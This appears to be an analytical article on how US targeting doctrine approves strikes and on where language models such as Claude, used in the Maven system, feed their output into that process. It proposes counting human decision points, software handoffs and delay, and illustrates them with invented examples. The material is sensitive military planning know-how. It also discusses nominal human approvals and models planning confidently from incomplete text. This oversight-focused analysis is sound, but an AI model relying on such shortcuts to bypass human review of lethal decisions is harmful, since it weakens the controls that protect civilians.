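# Counting the human decisions between a language model's output and a weapon effect

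## How a strike is planned and approved

Targeting means choosing what a military force will attack and matching a weapon to it. In the United States, targeting follows a written procedure, and intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers, planners and commanders work on or review a planned air strike before a crew takes off. Some of these people now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. The models summarize intelligence, draft plans, and help propose targets and pair them with aircraft and munitions. How closely any of these uses is connected to an explosion depends on who reads the model's text, who can refuse to act on it, and how much time they have.

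The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for operations that involve more than one service, is the main public account of the procedure. Commanders must follow it unless they judge their circumstances exceptional. A revision followed in April 2026, but it is not public.

### The process in outline

Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* gives a much shorter version, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* set out in March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran. CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a fuller version of the same analysis, adds the staff directorates and their usual abbreviations. The six steps below combine the two articles.

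1. A commander asks for options for attack in a particular scenario.
2. The intelligence directorate (J2) uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" works out which munition suits which target.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes, and the commander decides.
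5. The plans directorate (J5) turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate (J3) breaks the plan into air tasking orders, which tell units what to fly and strike, for up to two days ahead.

This is a fair sketch, but it leaves out the formal approval of the target list and whatever happens between the order and the aircraft. It also simplifies who writes the order. In the 2018 doctrine, the air component's operations center writes it. The air component is the part of the force that runs its air operations.

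The doctrine divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases. In the first, the joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and rank targets in the second phase, and in the third they analyze which weapons or other capabilities would work against them. In the fourth, the commander decides and planners assign forces. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the missions, and in the sixth, analysts assess the results. Staff can work on several phases at once.

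This cycle covers two kinds of targeting. Deliberate targeting is planned attack on targets, such as an ammunition store, that the staff know about and approve in advance. Dynamic targeting is attack on targets, such as a missile launcher on a truck, that appear or change too late for the planned process, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations.

### A building that stays where it is

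A target developer, usually an intelligence specialist, first studies the supply system around the ammunition store to assess how much the enemy depends on it and how quickly another site could replace it. The developer opens an electronic target folder with an identification number, imagery and a description of what the building does. Once the folder meets a set standard, the store joins a list of candidate targets.

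The target may then go through two reviews, vetting and validation, of which only validation is compulsory. In vetting, outside intelligence agencies check whether the building is what the developer thinks it is. The joint force commander decides when to request vetting and is not bound by the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requesting it for every target because the agencies could not keep up. In validation, a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when US forces may use force. If the store passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions attach to it, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it.

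A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, but it helps only if someone keeps it current. Defense One traced the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, to intelligence that still treated the school as part of a neighboring base.

Before the store on the target list can be attacked, one of the components of the force (air, land, maritime or special operations) has to nominate it for a particular period. Staff merge all the nominations into a draft priority list and draw a line across it where they expect the available aircraft and weapons to run out. The joint force commander, or a delegate, then approves, rejects or changes the draft. This is the central approval in deliberate targeting, and it applies to the list as a whole, in which the store is one entry.

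Three kinds of specialists shape the information the commander receives. The weaponeer calculates how many weapons of a given type would produce the desired damage, based on the building's size and hardness and on delivery details such as altitude and angle of fall. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. If that estimate exceeds the limit set for the region, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The lawyer, or staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of target and the forces assigned to it. A central legal test is proportionality, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers advise on that test but do not hold engagement authority, the power of a designated commander to order an attack on a target.

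Air planners then assign an aircraft, a munition, an aimpoint and a time to the strike on the store. The air component commander approves their plan, and the operations center issues the air tasking order. The doctrine's notional timeline for all this is 72 hours. Because the work overlaps, the staff are usually handling at least five daily orders at once, including one that crews are flying, one that planners are writing for the next day and one already flown that analysts are assessing.

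Even then, the decision can still change. The crew's unit does its own detailed planning, and during execution the staff check that the store is accurately located and still worth hitting. If it becomes apparent that the building is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Doctrine cannot show how often anyone does so at this late point.

### A launcher that moves

The launcher carries a ballistic missile and can drive away. The staff know that the enemy has such launchers, but nobody knows where this one is. The joint force commander has already declared these launchers "time-sensitive" targets. Only this commander can give that label, which justifies diverting sensors and weapons from other work. The launcher is handled in six steps within the fifth phase of the larger targeting cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

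A drone, a radar warning receiver or a special operations team first detects a possible launcher. Analysts then decide whether it is a target that needs immediate action, one that can wait for the deliberate process, one that the staff had already planned to hit, or no target at all. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. In the "fix" step, they point more sensors at the launcher, confirm what it is and refine its position to the accuracy that the weapon needs. They also estimate how long it will remain exposed, which sets the deadline for everyone else. In the "track" step, they keep it in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff go back to fixing it and perhaps to finding it again.

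Most of the decisions come in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Operations staff validate the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They check for restrictions, choose possible weapons, estimate collateral damage and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way. The director of the operations center normally recommends which aircraft or missile battery should take the job, and which other target should wait as a result. A commander with engagement authority then approves or rejects the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this step can be slow because it has so many requirements, and they let staff start parts of it before the earlier steps are finished.

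In the "engage" step, the operations center sends the order, and the crew must receive and understand it. Checks on the launcher's identity continue throughout the attack. Analysts then make a first estimate of the damage, and a commander may authorize a second attempt after a confirmed miss.

Many of the same specialists therefore review both the launcher and the store, but they review the launcher in a hurry, and often under a more junior commander. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs recommend giving authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew, and deciding as much as possible beforehand. That is sensible, but it means the senior commander makes part of the judgment about launchers in general, before anyone has seen this one. The general standards for intelligence stay the same in dynamic targeting, but the intelligence may be less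 detailed.

An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, fix, track and attack a target by itself, with a much shorter approval process. The doctrine gives an intermediate example from Afghanistan. The task force there had already prioritized a target for a lethal strike and assigned intelligence assets to identify and track it, preparation that took far longer than the attack itself. Intelligence sources then found the target near an isolated village one night in September 2003. Imagery specialists assessed the likely collateral damage, an AC-130 gunship identified the target, and the crew received clearance to fire.

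### Where software comes in

This work was already done on computers in 2018. One national database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. Weaponeering programs proposed pairings of weapon and aircraft, and staff sent approved target lists electronically to the systems used to command the force. No single tool covered the whole process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commanders to automate more of the cycle, but warned about data that flows from machine to machine. In their example, a person who receives weather data this way may not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster ever reviewed it.

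The Maven Smart System now covers much of this process. Built by the data company Palantir, it is the US military's main software platform for fusing intelligence, managing targets and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These feed a shared map on which users can follow events, pick out a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons and order a strike. CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people use the system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* indicates the workload: US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or roughly 340 a day.

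Defense One reported that under Pentagon policy, humans select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Neither statement specifies how many people decide, what they look at or how long they have.

### Language models and computer vision

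Maven contains several kinds of artificial intelligence, which press accounts often treat as one. The older kind is computer vision. A detection model draws a box around an object in a frame of drone or satellite video and labels the object, for example as a type of vehicle. In Maven the box appears in yellow on the user's screen, and an analyst can check the label by looking at what is inside the box.

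A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, and the software around it determines what that text can do. The text may be prose for a person to read, such as a summary of forty reports. If the program requires a fixed format, the text fills the fields of a form, such as a site name, a pair of coordinates and a priority. If the program treats certain text as an instruction, the output becomes a call to other software, perhaps a database search or a request for a list of nearby aircraft, which can run with or without a person looking at it first. Checking such output is harder than checking a box drawn on an image. If a summary states that a warehouse supplies a rocket unit, the analyst has to go back to the reports behind the sentence.

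Computer vision and language models can also work in sequence. In an interview that CSIS cites, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described language models that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. A language model could then repeat a wrong image label in the fluent text an analyst reads.

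Claude's role in Maven during the Iran war is less certain. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Defense One, following Joshi, says that Claude helped to coordinate the other parts of Maven and did not recommend targets directly. Forecast International says that Claude does not perform Maven's object detection, but acknowledges that its account of the system's internals is somewhat speculative. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a model that summarizes what is known about a site and passes the summary to another program has helped to identify a target without recommending one.

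It is more useful to ask where in the process a model's output enters. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists the tasks within targeting that Maven's AI tools support, from fusing intelligence to matching targets with weapons. For language models, four roles matter most:

- **Summaries:** the model condenses reports, intercepts or detections into text for an analyst, typically while staff are still developing a target or trying to fix its position.
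- **Courses of action:** the model drafts one or more proposed ways to carry out a mission, each with its forces, sequence and timing, for planners to compare and a commander to choose from.
- **Target nomination:** the model's output proposes a specific person, place or object for attack, so that it enters the approval process.
- **Asset tasking:** the model's output helps to assign a particular aircraft, launcher, drone or munition to a target, which in dynamic targeting can leave little to come except the commander's decision and the order to the crew.

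## How to count decisions, handoffs and delays

A model's role gives only a rough idea of how close its output comes to a strike. At one headquarters, a summary of drone reports may pass through an analyst, a targeting officer, a commander and an aircrew before anyone fires. At another, the same summary may need only one approval. Someone comparing the two can trace the output and record how many people can still stop the strike (H), how many times the output moves between programs (S), and how long the whole process takes (T).

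No government or standards body appears to have published a count of this kind, so the three values have no official standing. They are useful only if two people who read the same sources get the same figures, which requires strict definitions.

### Drawing the graph

The analyst first draws the workflow as a directed graph, a diagram of points connected by arrows. The graph begins with one output of the model, such as a paragraph about a truck, and ends with the weapon effect, the moment a munition strikes or detonates. Each point in between is a person's step or a program. Each arrow shows the output, or something derived from it, moving from one point to the next. If a headquarters uses models in several places, each output needs its own graph, because fewer people handle an output that enters the workflow late.

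Commanders rarely read a model's words directly, so "derived from it" needs a test. A person's step belongs on the graph if a different output could have changed what that person saw. This includes a pilot who receives only a pair of coordinates, if they came from the model's text, but excludes a weather officer whose forecast would have been the same regardless of the model's output.

Most workflows have several routes to the weapon effect. Where a route branches, the analyst has to find out whether the output must pass through only one branch or both. If either a duty officer or a deputy can approve a target, the route includes one of them. If one officer must check the airspace while another estimates the damage to nearby buildings, the route includes both, even though they work in parallel.

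The analyst then reports three values for each route:

- **H, human decision points.** A decision point is a step at which a named person, after seeing the model's output or something derived from it, can stop or change what follows. A job title is enough to name someone.
- **S, software handoffs.** A handoff is a transfer of the output from one program to another. It is manual if a person re-enters the output and automatic if the programs pass it on by themselves.
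- **T, delay.** This is the time of the weapon effect minus the time of the model's output. Beside it goes the part available for human review, in minutes and as a share of T.

H needs two figures, one for the usual path (the route staff take most often) and one for the shortest path (the permitted route with the fewest decision points). If two permitted routes tie, the faster one is the shortest path. The shortest path shows how few decision points staff could go through under the rules if they were in a hurry.

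The word "permitted" excludes some routes that the machinery could take. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril. The Altius can complete a mission by itself under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. As long as the operating procedure requires that decision, a route without it is not the shortest permitted path. The analyst should still note that route, because new orders could permit it without any change to the drone.

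S is the least reliable of the three values, because nobody outside a military network can be sure where one program ends and another begins. A workable rule is to count a handoff only where a source names two separate products or modules and shows data passing between them. Under this rule, a low S may mean that the software is well integrated or that the public knows little about it. The split between manual and automatic transfers is more informative, because someone who retypes coordinates may notice a mistake or introduce a new one, while an automatic transfer can pass on a mistake without anyone looking at it. Retyping adds to H only if the person doing it can also refuse.

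Review time at a decision point runs from when a person can examine the material to when that person must decide. A folder that waits overnight for someone to come on duty adds hours to T but not to review time. If two people review the same target simultaneously, the analyst counts those minutes once so that review time can't exceed T.

### Who and what to count

A person counts toward H only if they have the authority, information and time to refuse. An approval is effective if the person has all three, and nominal if it exists in the procedure but the person lacks at least one. When evidence shows that an approval is nominal, the analyst removes it from H and lists it separately. Often, though, a written procedure gives someone the authority to refuse, but no public source shows what that person saw or for how long. The step then stays in H, so H is an upper limit on the number of effective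 approvals.

The information people see can affect which requests they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could approve or refuse requests from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. With a conventional approval prompt, they approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, more than half. With a chronological log, which gave them more facts, they approved 39. With a third display, which organized the same facts differently, they approved 29, but the difference between the log and this display could be due to chance. Participants may also have become more cautious about legitimate requests, since approvals of these fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the third display. The experiment did not involve approving strikes.

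There is no accepted minimum time for a human decision. Published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells.

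Viteznik relies largely on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. This is a weak guide to reviewing a model's text, because an analyst has to open the reports behind a summary, while a driver only has to look at the road. Viteznik also describes the downing of a Tornado, an allied aircraft, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the Patriot missile operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Five seconds can therefore serve only as a cutoff below which an approval is nominal. An approval given more time may be nominal too.

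The count excludes advisers because they cannot stop a strike themselves. A military lawyer's advice goes in a note beside the commander's decision. This probably understates lawyers' influence, since a commander who overrules one takes a serious risk, but the alternative is to guess how often commanders follow their advice.

Two people who look at the same screen in one meeting add one to H, because they see the same information and the junior may follow the senior. If each can veto the strike alone, they add two. Separate approvals can also share an error, but H does not measure that.

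A commander who signs a list of 40 targets could have crossed out any of them, so the signature counts as one decision for each target. The analyst flags these decisions as a batch and divides the review time by the number of targets. A one-hour meeting about 40 targets averages 90 seconds per target. The commander surely didn't spend equal time on each, but without a record of the meeting, the average is the fairest estimate.

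Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The approval covered the formation, and it is unclear whether it also covers any tank the drones then find nearby. A count should treat a batch approval as covering only the targets that the person who gave it could have picked out, and as permission given in advance for any others.

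Such permissions go on a separate list if they came before the model's output, because the people who gave them could not react to an output that did not yet exist. Examples include rules of engagement, the delegation of authority to a junior commander, and a declaration that all missile launchers are time-sensitive targets. This earlier work is no less valuable. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that carefully set rules matter most in novel and ambiguous situations, where a person's intuition under stress is most likely to fail. If so, a workflow with good rules and a low H could be safer than one with many hurried approvals. Adding permissions and approvals together would hide that difference.

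T runs until the weapon effect, so it includes any flight time after the last chance to abort, which review time excludes. The length of that period depends on the weapon. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on impact, and gave up control only at the final dive. Most of that flight therefore counts as review time. The flight of a missile that nobody can redirect after launch counts only toward T.

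The count restarts if a commander rejects a plan and the staff ask the model a new question. Otherwise, a workflow that produced many bad drafts would seem to have many safeguards.

### An invented example

Suppose that a language model at an imaginary headquarters reads drone reports and intercepted messages, and writes that a truck beside a quarry is carrying rockets. These are the two permitted routes from that sentence to a strike, with the decision points in bold:

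- Usual path: model → **analyst** → target program → **targeting officer** → weapon-pairing program → **commander** → crew display → **aircrew** → weapon effect
- Shortcut: model → target program → weapon-pairing program → **targeting officer** → crew display → **aircrew** → weapon effect

On the usual path, the analyst has ten minutes to compare the sentence with the original reports, then spends two minutes typing the location into the target program. The targeting officer has eight minutes to validate the target. The programs take one minute to find a suitable aircraft and missile, and the commander has six minutes to approve the attack. The aircraft needs eight minutes to get into position. The crew has three minutes to confirm that the truck is the right one, and the missile flies for one minute, during which nobody can call it back. A lawyer sits beside the commander and a deputy watches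 the same screen, but neither has a veto, so H is four.

The shortcut can be used only because the commander has already declared rocket trucks time-sensitive and delegated engagement authority to the targeting officer. The model's output now fills in a form, which passes straight through both programs in a few seconds. The officer has two minutes to approve the target and the weapon together. An aircraft is already overhead and needs two minutes to line up. The crew has one minute, and the missile again flies for one minute.

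| | Usual path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 2 |
| S | 3 (1 manual, 2 automatic) | 3 (all automatic) |
| T | 39 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Available for review | 27 minutes (69%) | 3 minutes (50%) |
| Earlier permissions | Rules of engagement | Rules of engagement, time-sensitive declaration, delegated authority |

H falls by half, but review time falls proportionally more, from 27 minutes to three. The shortcut also removes the only person who read the original reports. The officer and the crew can check whether there is a truck beside the quarry, but the model's text may be their only reason to think it contains rockets. An analyst should therefore identify the decision makers as well as count them.

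If the targeting officer on the usual path used a batch signature to approve this truck and eleven other targets in the same eight minutes, H would still be four, with a flag. But the officer's review time for the truck would fall to 40 seconds, and the total for the path would fall to 19 minutes and 40 seconds.

### Loops and levels

People who discuss military AI usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Otherwise, the person is out of the loop. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to weapons the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" to those it calls operator-supervised.

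Both routes to the truck have a person in the loop, but so would a process with ten approvals, so the phrase doesn't specify how many decisions people make. Official assurances are no more specific. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, from Task & Purpose, reports that US military leaders have repeatedly said AI will not replace humans as the final decision makers on strikes. If that is accurate, H is at least one.

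The Pentagon's categories also describe weapons, but a language model at a headquarters is usually not part of a weapon. Just Security makes this point about AI agents that would gather information and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear which category, if any, these agents fit.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an engineering study of how people work with remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward, it acts on its own and tells the person less and less.

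Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then have a high level for analysis and a low one for action. This describes military software better than a single level would, because such software often automates one function and leaves the next to a person.

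The model in the example would still have the same level on both paths, because on each it analyzes reports and offers one conclusion. The workflow around it differs, and H, S and T reflect that difference because they describe where a model sits in a chain, while the levels grade a system or a function.

The level of automation captures a difference that the count misses. An officer who sees three trucks that might carry rockets is better placed to doubt the model than one who sees only the truck by the quarry, but H is the same for both. It therefore makes sense to report the level as well, where the evidence allows.

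Claims for both approaches should be modest. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in a briefing on *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework for autonomous systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with machines, doubt that laboratory findings about levels of automation apply to complex workplaces. They cite an influential review in which only four of 18 studies included anyone other than students. There is even less evidence for H, S and T, because nobody has tested whether they predict mistaken strikes.

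### The closest precedents

Several earlier frameworks do part of the same job. The nearest official one is in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), from talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. It lists six "touch points" between humans and machines:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
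- deployment, training, command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

The list covers the whole life of a weapon, but only "use and abort" and some command and control work can fall between a particular output and a particular explosion. Most of the other touch points would go on the list of earlier permissions. The experts also noted that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, which is a good reason not to grade the weapon as a whole.

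*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, is the closest work in spirit to this kind of count. It maps human decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shows how decisions at one level influence those at another. It also reports that most governments want human control to mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment. The map is a framework for discussion and doesn't count decisions or measure time, but counting decision points builds on the same idea.

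*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) offers a five-level scale for military AI, from software that assists to software that adapts and acts by itself. It defines meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs. This is close to the rule that a person must be able to refuse, but broader because it accepts involvement through design decisions made well before the output. The paper also calls for compulsory human checkpoints and decision logs that others can audit. Such logs would supply the times that outside analysts usually lack.

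*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, places the sharing of agency between people and machines on a spectrum. A spectrum describes the quality of a person's choice better than a whole number can. H only counts the people who had a choice at all.

### Grading the evidence

Armed forces rarely publish the workflows that an analyst would need to draw, so an exact-looking H may rest on one remark at a press conference. The analyst can make this visible by grading the evidence for each step:

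- **A:** an official document, such as doctrine or a regulation
- **B:** a named official who speaks on the record
- **C:** an unnamed source
- **D:** a vendor's demonstration or marketing

The grades rank sources from strongest to weakest support for a claim about a real workflow, but a higher grade does not always mean a more candid source. Doctrine is good evidence of what commanders permit but poor evidence of what tired staff do on a night shift. A named official may know the usual workflow well but have reason to describe it favorably. An unnamed insider may be more candid, but outsiders cannot check the account. A vendor's demonstration shows what the software can do but may omit approvals that the customer adds.

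H, S and T each get the lowest grade among the steps used to work them out. A step that a source does not mention may still have happened, so the analyst should record the count as a minimum, such as "at least two", and leave a value blank if there is no evidence for it.

Each claim gets its own grade, because one article can contain several kinds of evidence. Defense One's article on Claude at Central Command includes a grade B claim, Admiral Cooper's statement that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. It also repeats a grade C claim from an unnamed Pentagon logistics programmer, who told the outlet *Week in Worcester* that the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" with many core operational decisions.

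The article's suggestion that Claude is an add-on to Maven rather than a necessary part of it is an inference, based partly on the fact that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. An inference gets the same grade as the evidence behind it, or no grade if there is no such evidence.

Even a graded claim may not fit any of the three values. Cooper's remark about seconds, for example, cannot be used as a figure for T, because it describes how quickly planners finish a task, and T runs until the munition lands.

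## Summaries and courses of action

Summarizing reports and drafting plans are the two roles furthest from the weapon. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* cites a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. This is grade C evidence because the article does not name the spokesperson.

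### How a report becomes a database entry

In an invented example, an informant with a mixed record tells an intelligence officer that a cousin saw men carry long crates into a warehouse in March. The cousin thought the crates held rocket motors, but they may have held irrigation pipe. The informant has not been near the warehouse since. The officer writes this down, with the usual cautions about the source, and files it among thousands of other reports.

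Months later, an intelligence analyst wants to know where a rocket brigade keeps its supplies. Maven has a tool called Maven Threads that lets users upload documents and run tasks on them, according to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. The analyst uploads 200 reports and asks for a summary of the brigade's storage sites. The model receives the text of those reports and the analyst's instruction, but not the officer's private opinion of the informant or any report the analyst forgot to upload. Its summary includes this sentence: "The brigade stores rocket motors in a warehouse by the river."

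The sentence leaves out the cousin, the pipe and the date. It also overstates the report by presenting a single sighting in March as something the brigade does now. An analyst who checks it quickly will find a warehouse, crates and rocket motors in the original, and may well stop checking there.

The analyst then opens a target folder and types "rocket motor storage" in the description field, which has little room for a qualifier such as "possibly". Anyone who searches the database for storage sites will find the warehouse listed alongside buildings that analysts have watched for years. If another analyst later asks a model about the warehouse, the model may draw on both the report and the folder, and they will seem to be two sources that agree even though one was copied from the other. The outdated intelligence behind the Minab strike shows how long a wrong entry can go uncorrected, whoever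 wrote it.

### How much text, and how many errors

Defense officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work, according to Terrill of *Military Times*. The officials are unnamed, so this is another grade C claim, and "processes" could mean anything from indexing a page for search to summarizing it. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need an eight-hour day to read 6 million pages.

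The Pentagon spokesperson gave a different measure, saying that at one point during the war with Iran, Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens in a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model takes in and produces. A page holds perhaps 600 of them, so 6 million pages would account for less than 4 billion. The rest could be computer code, or the same documents fed to models repeatedly. Readers cannot tell from either figure how many summaries the models wrote.

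The growth rates are more informative because they suggest that the amount of text going through the models grew much faster than the number of people who could check it. The spokesperson put the month-to-month rise in classified use of Maven at 89%, without defining "use", and the rise in peak daily tokens at 4,425%, or about 45-fold. The number of users roughly doubled over a longer period, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

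How often a summary omits or overstates something depends on the model and the material. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) lists invented facts and omissions among the known weaknesses of these models. Air Force colonel John Ohlund has warned that models may not be trained on military jargon and acronyms. An error rate measured on news stories or medical papers would therefore be a rough guide to errors in summaries of intercepted messages full of code names.

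The evidence is better on how models plan from incomplete text, as they would if they worked from a bad summary. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model was asked for a plan, first from the full text and then with some of the sentences deleted. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 out of 1 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When more than 40% was missing, the models didn't usually become cautious or ask for clarification. If the passages on terrain and civilians were gone but the troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers.

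Contradictions hurt performance more. Claude's score dropped to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical details, because the models tended to follow one version and ignore the other. A summary with the same flaw would present a building's disputed status as settled.

These scores call for some caution. The three models that graded the plans, using checklists from military law experts, were also among the nine tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, they matched the human experts' legal judgments in 85% to 93% of cases, which is good but not close enough to trust small differences between models.

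### Seven approvals and one reader

Suppose that the warehouse goes through deliberate targeting as the 2018 US doctrine describes it. The model's sentence then passes through these decision points:

1. The intelligence analyst, who reads the summary and fills in the folder
2. The head of the validation board
3. The component commander, whose staff nominate the warehouse for attack
4. The joint force commander or a delegate, who approves the target list
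5. The air component commander, who approves the air plan
6. The operations center's duty chief, whose staff check the target again on the day
7. The crew

H is therefore at least seven on the usual path, although two of the commanders approve whole lists or plans, so their decisions need a batch flag. The shortest path is dynamic targeting, which the staff might use if someone reported trucks loading at the warehouse tonight. It involves the intelligence analyst, an operations officer, a commander with engagement authority and the crew, so H is four, or three if the commander has delegated that authority to the operations officer.

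Seven human decisions is a high count, but only the first is made with the original report open. The board decides whether a rocket store is a lawful target that fits the commander's guidance, which it is. The joint force commander decides whether a rocket store is worth the aircraft, and the crew has to find the right building. They can all do their jobs properly and still strike a warehouse full of pipe, because none of them has to check whether it holds rockets.

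Vetting by outside intelligence agencies is designed to catch this, but it is optional, and the agencies could not handle every target. The number of targets in wartime makes rereading harder still. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS. A commander who spent one minute on each folder would need almost 17 hours. The staff had surely prepared many of those targets earlier, so they had more time to check the entries, but the entries were also more likely to be out of date by the time of the strikes.

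People wrote careless summaries long before language models existed, and models might free up time for better ones. In an interview cited by CSIS, Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said staff once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If a model does the gathering, analysts could spend that time reading the original reports. Whether they do depends on how many more targets their commanders ask for in the time saved.

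A partial fix would be to attach the original passage to every database entry and log who opens it. The number of people who read the source, which is at most one for the warehouse, could then be reported beside H.

### From a draft plan to a crew

Planning software of this kind has moved from demonstration to use in about three years. In 2023, Palantir published a video in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action, and starts parts of a plan from the same screen. CSIS notes that the video illustrated capabilities Palantir was still planning, so it is grade D evidence.

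COA-GPT, a 2024 research system, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate courses of action quickly. Li and colleagues link it to US Army planning and warn that if developers evaluate such systems by enemy casualties or captured ground, the systems may repeat the historical mistake of treating attrition as victory.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a bigger effort, Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded it in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The unit wants language models and simulations to draft plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Because the software would draft both plans and orders, its output could enter the process before and after the commander's choice.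 Fewer people would have a chance to catch an error in a draft order than in a draft plan, so the human decisions that follow each need a separate count.

Suppose that a headquarters wants to cut off the rocket brigade's supplies, and a model drafts five courses of action. Planners discard any that the force can't carry out, rewrite the others, and work through how the enemy might respond. They compare the remaining options on factors such as risk, speed and the munitions needed. The commander picks one, combines two, or tells the planners to start again. Staff turn the choice into orders, and the components nominate targets that serve it. The crew that bombs a bridge a few days later may never see the plan.

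If the staff had already validated the bridge, the decisions are made by the lead planner, the commander who picks the plan, and the last five people on the warehouse's path. The validation board would also make a decision if the bridge were a new target.

| | Summary | Course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Summary feeds a target folder for a planned strike | Draft plan leads to a planned strike on a validated target |
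| H, usual path | At least 7 | At least 7 |
| H, shortest path | 3, with delegated authority | 3, for a small plan in dynamic targeting |
| S | At least 1, automatic | At least 1, automatic |
| T, usual path | 72 hours or more | 72 hours or more |
| Available for review | No evidence | No evidence |
| Grade | C | C |

The only certain handoff is the electronic transfer of approved target lists to the systems that command the force, which the 2018 doctrine already describes. The 72-hour figure comes from the doctrine's notional planning timeline and is not a measurement. T could be far longer for a building that sits in a database for months.

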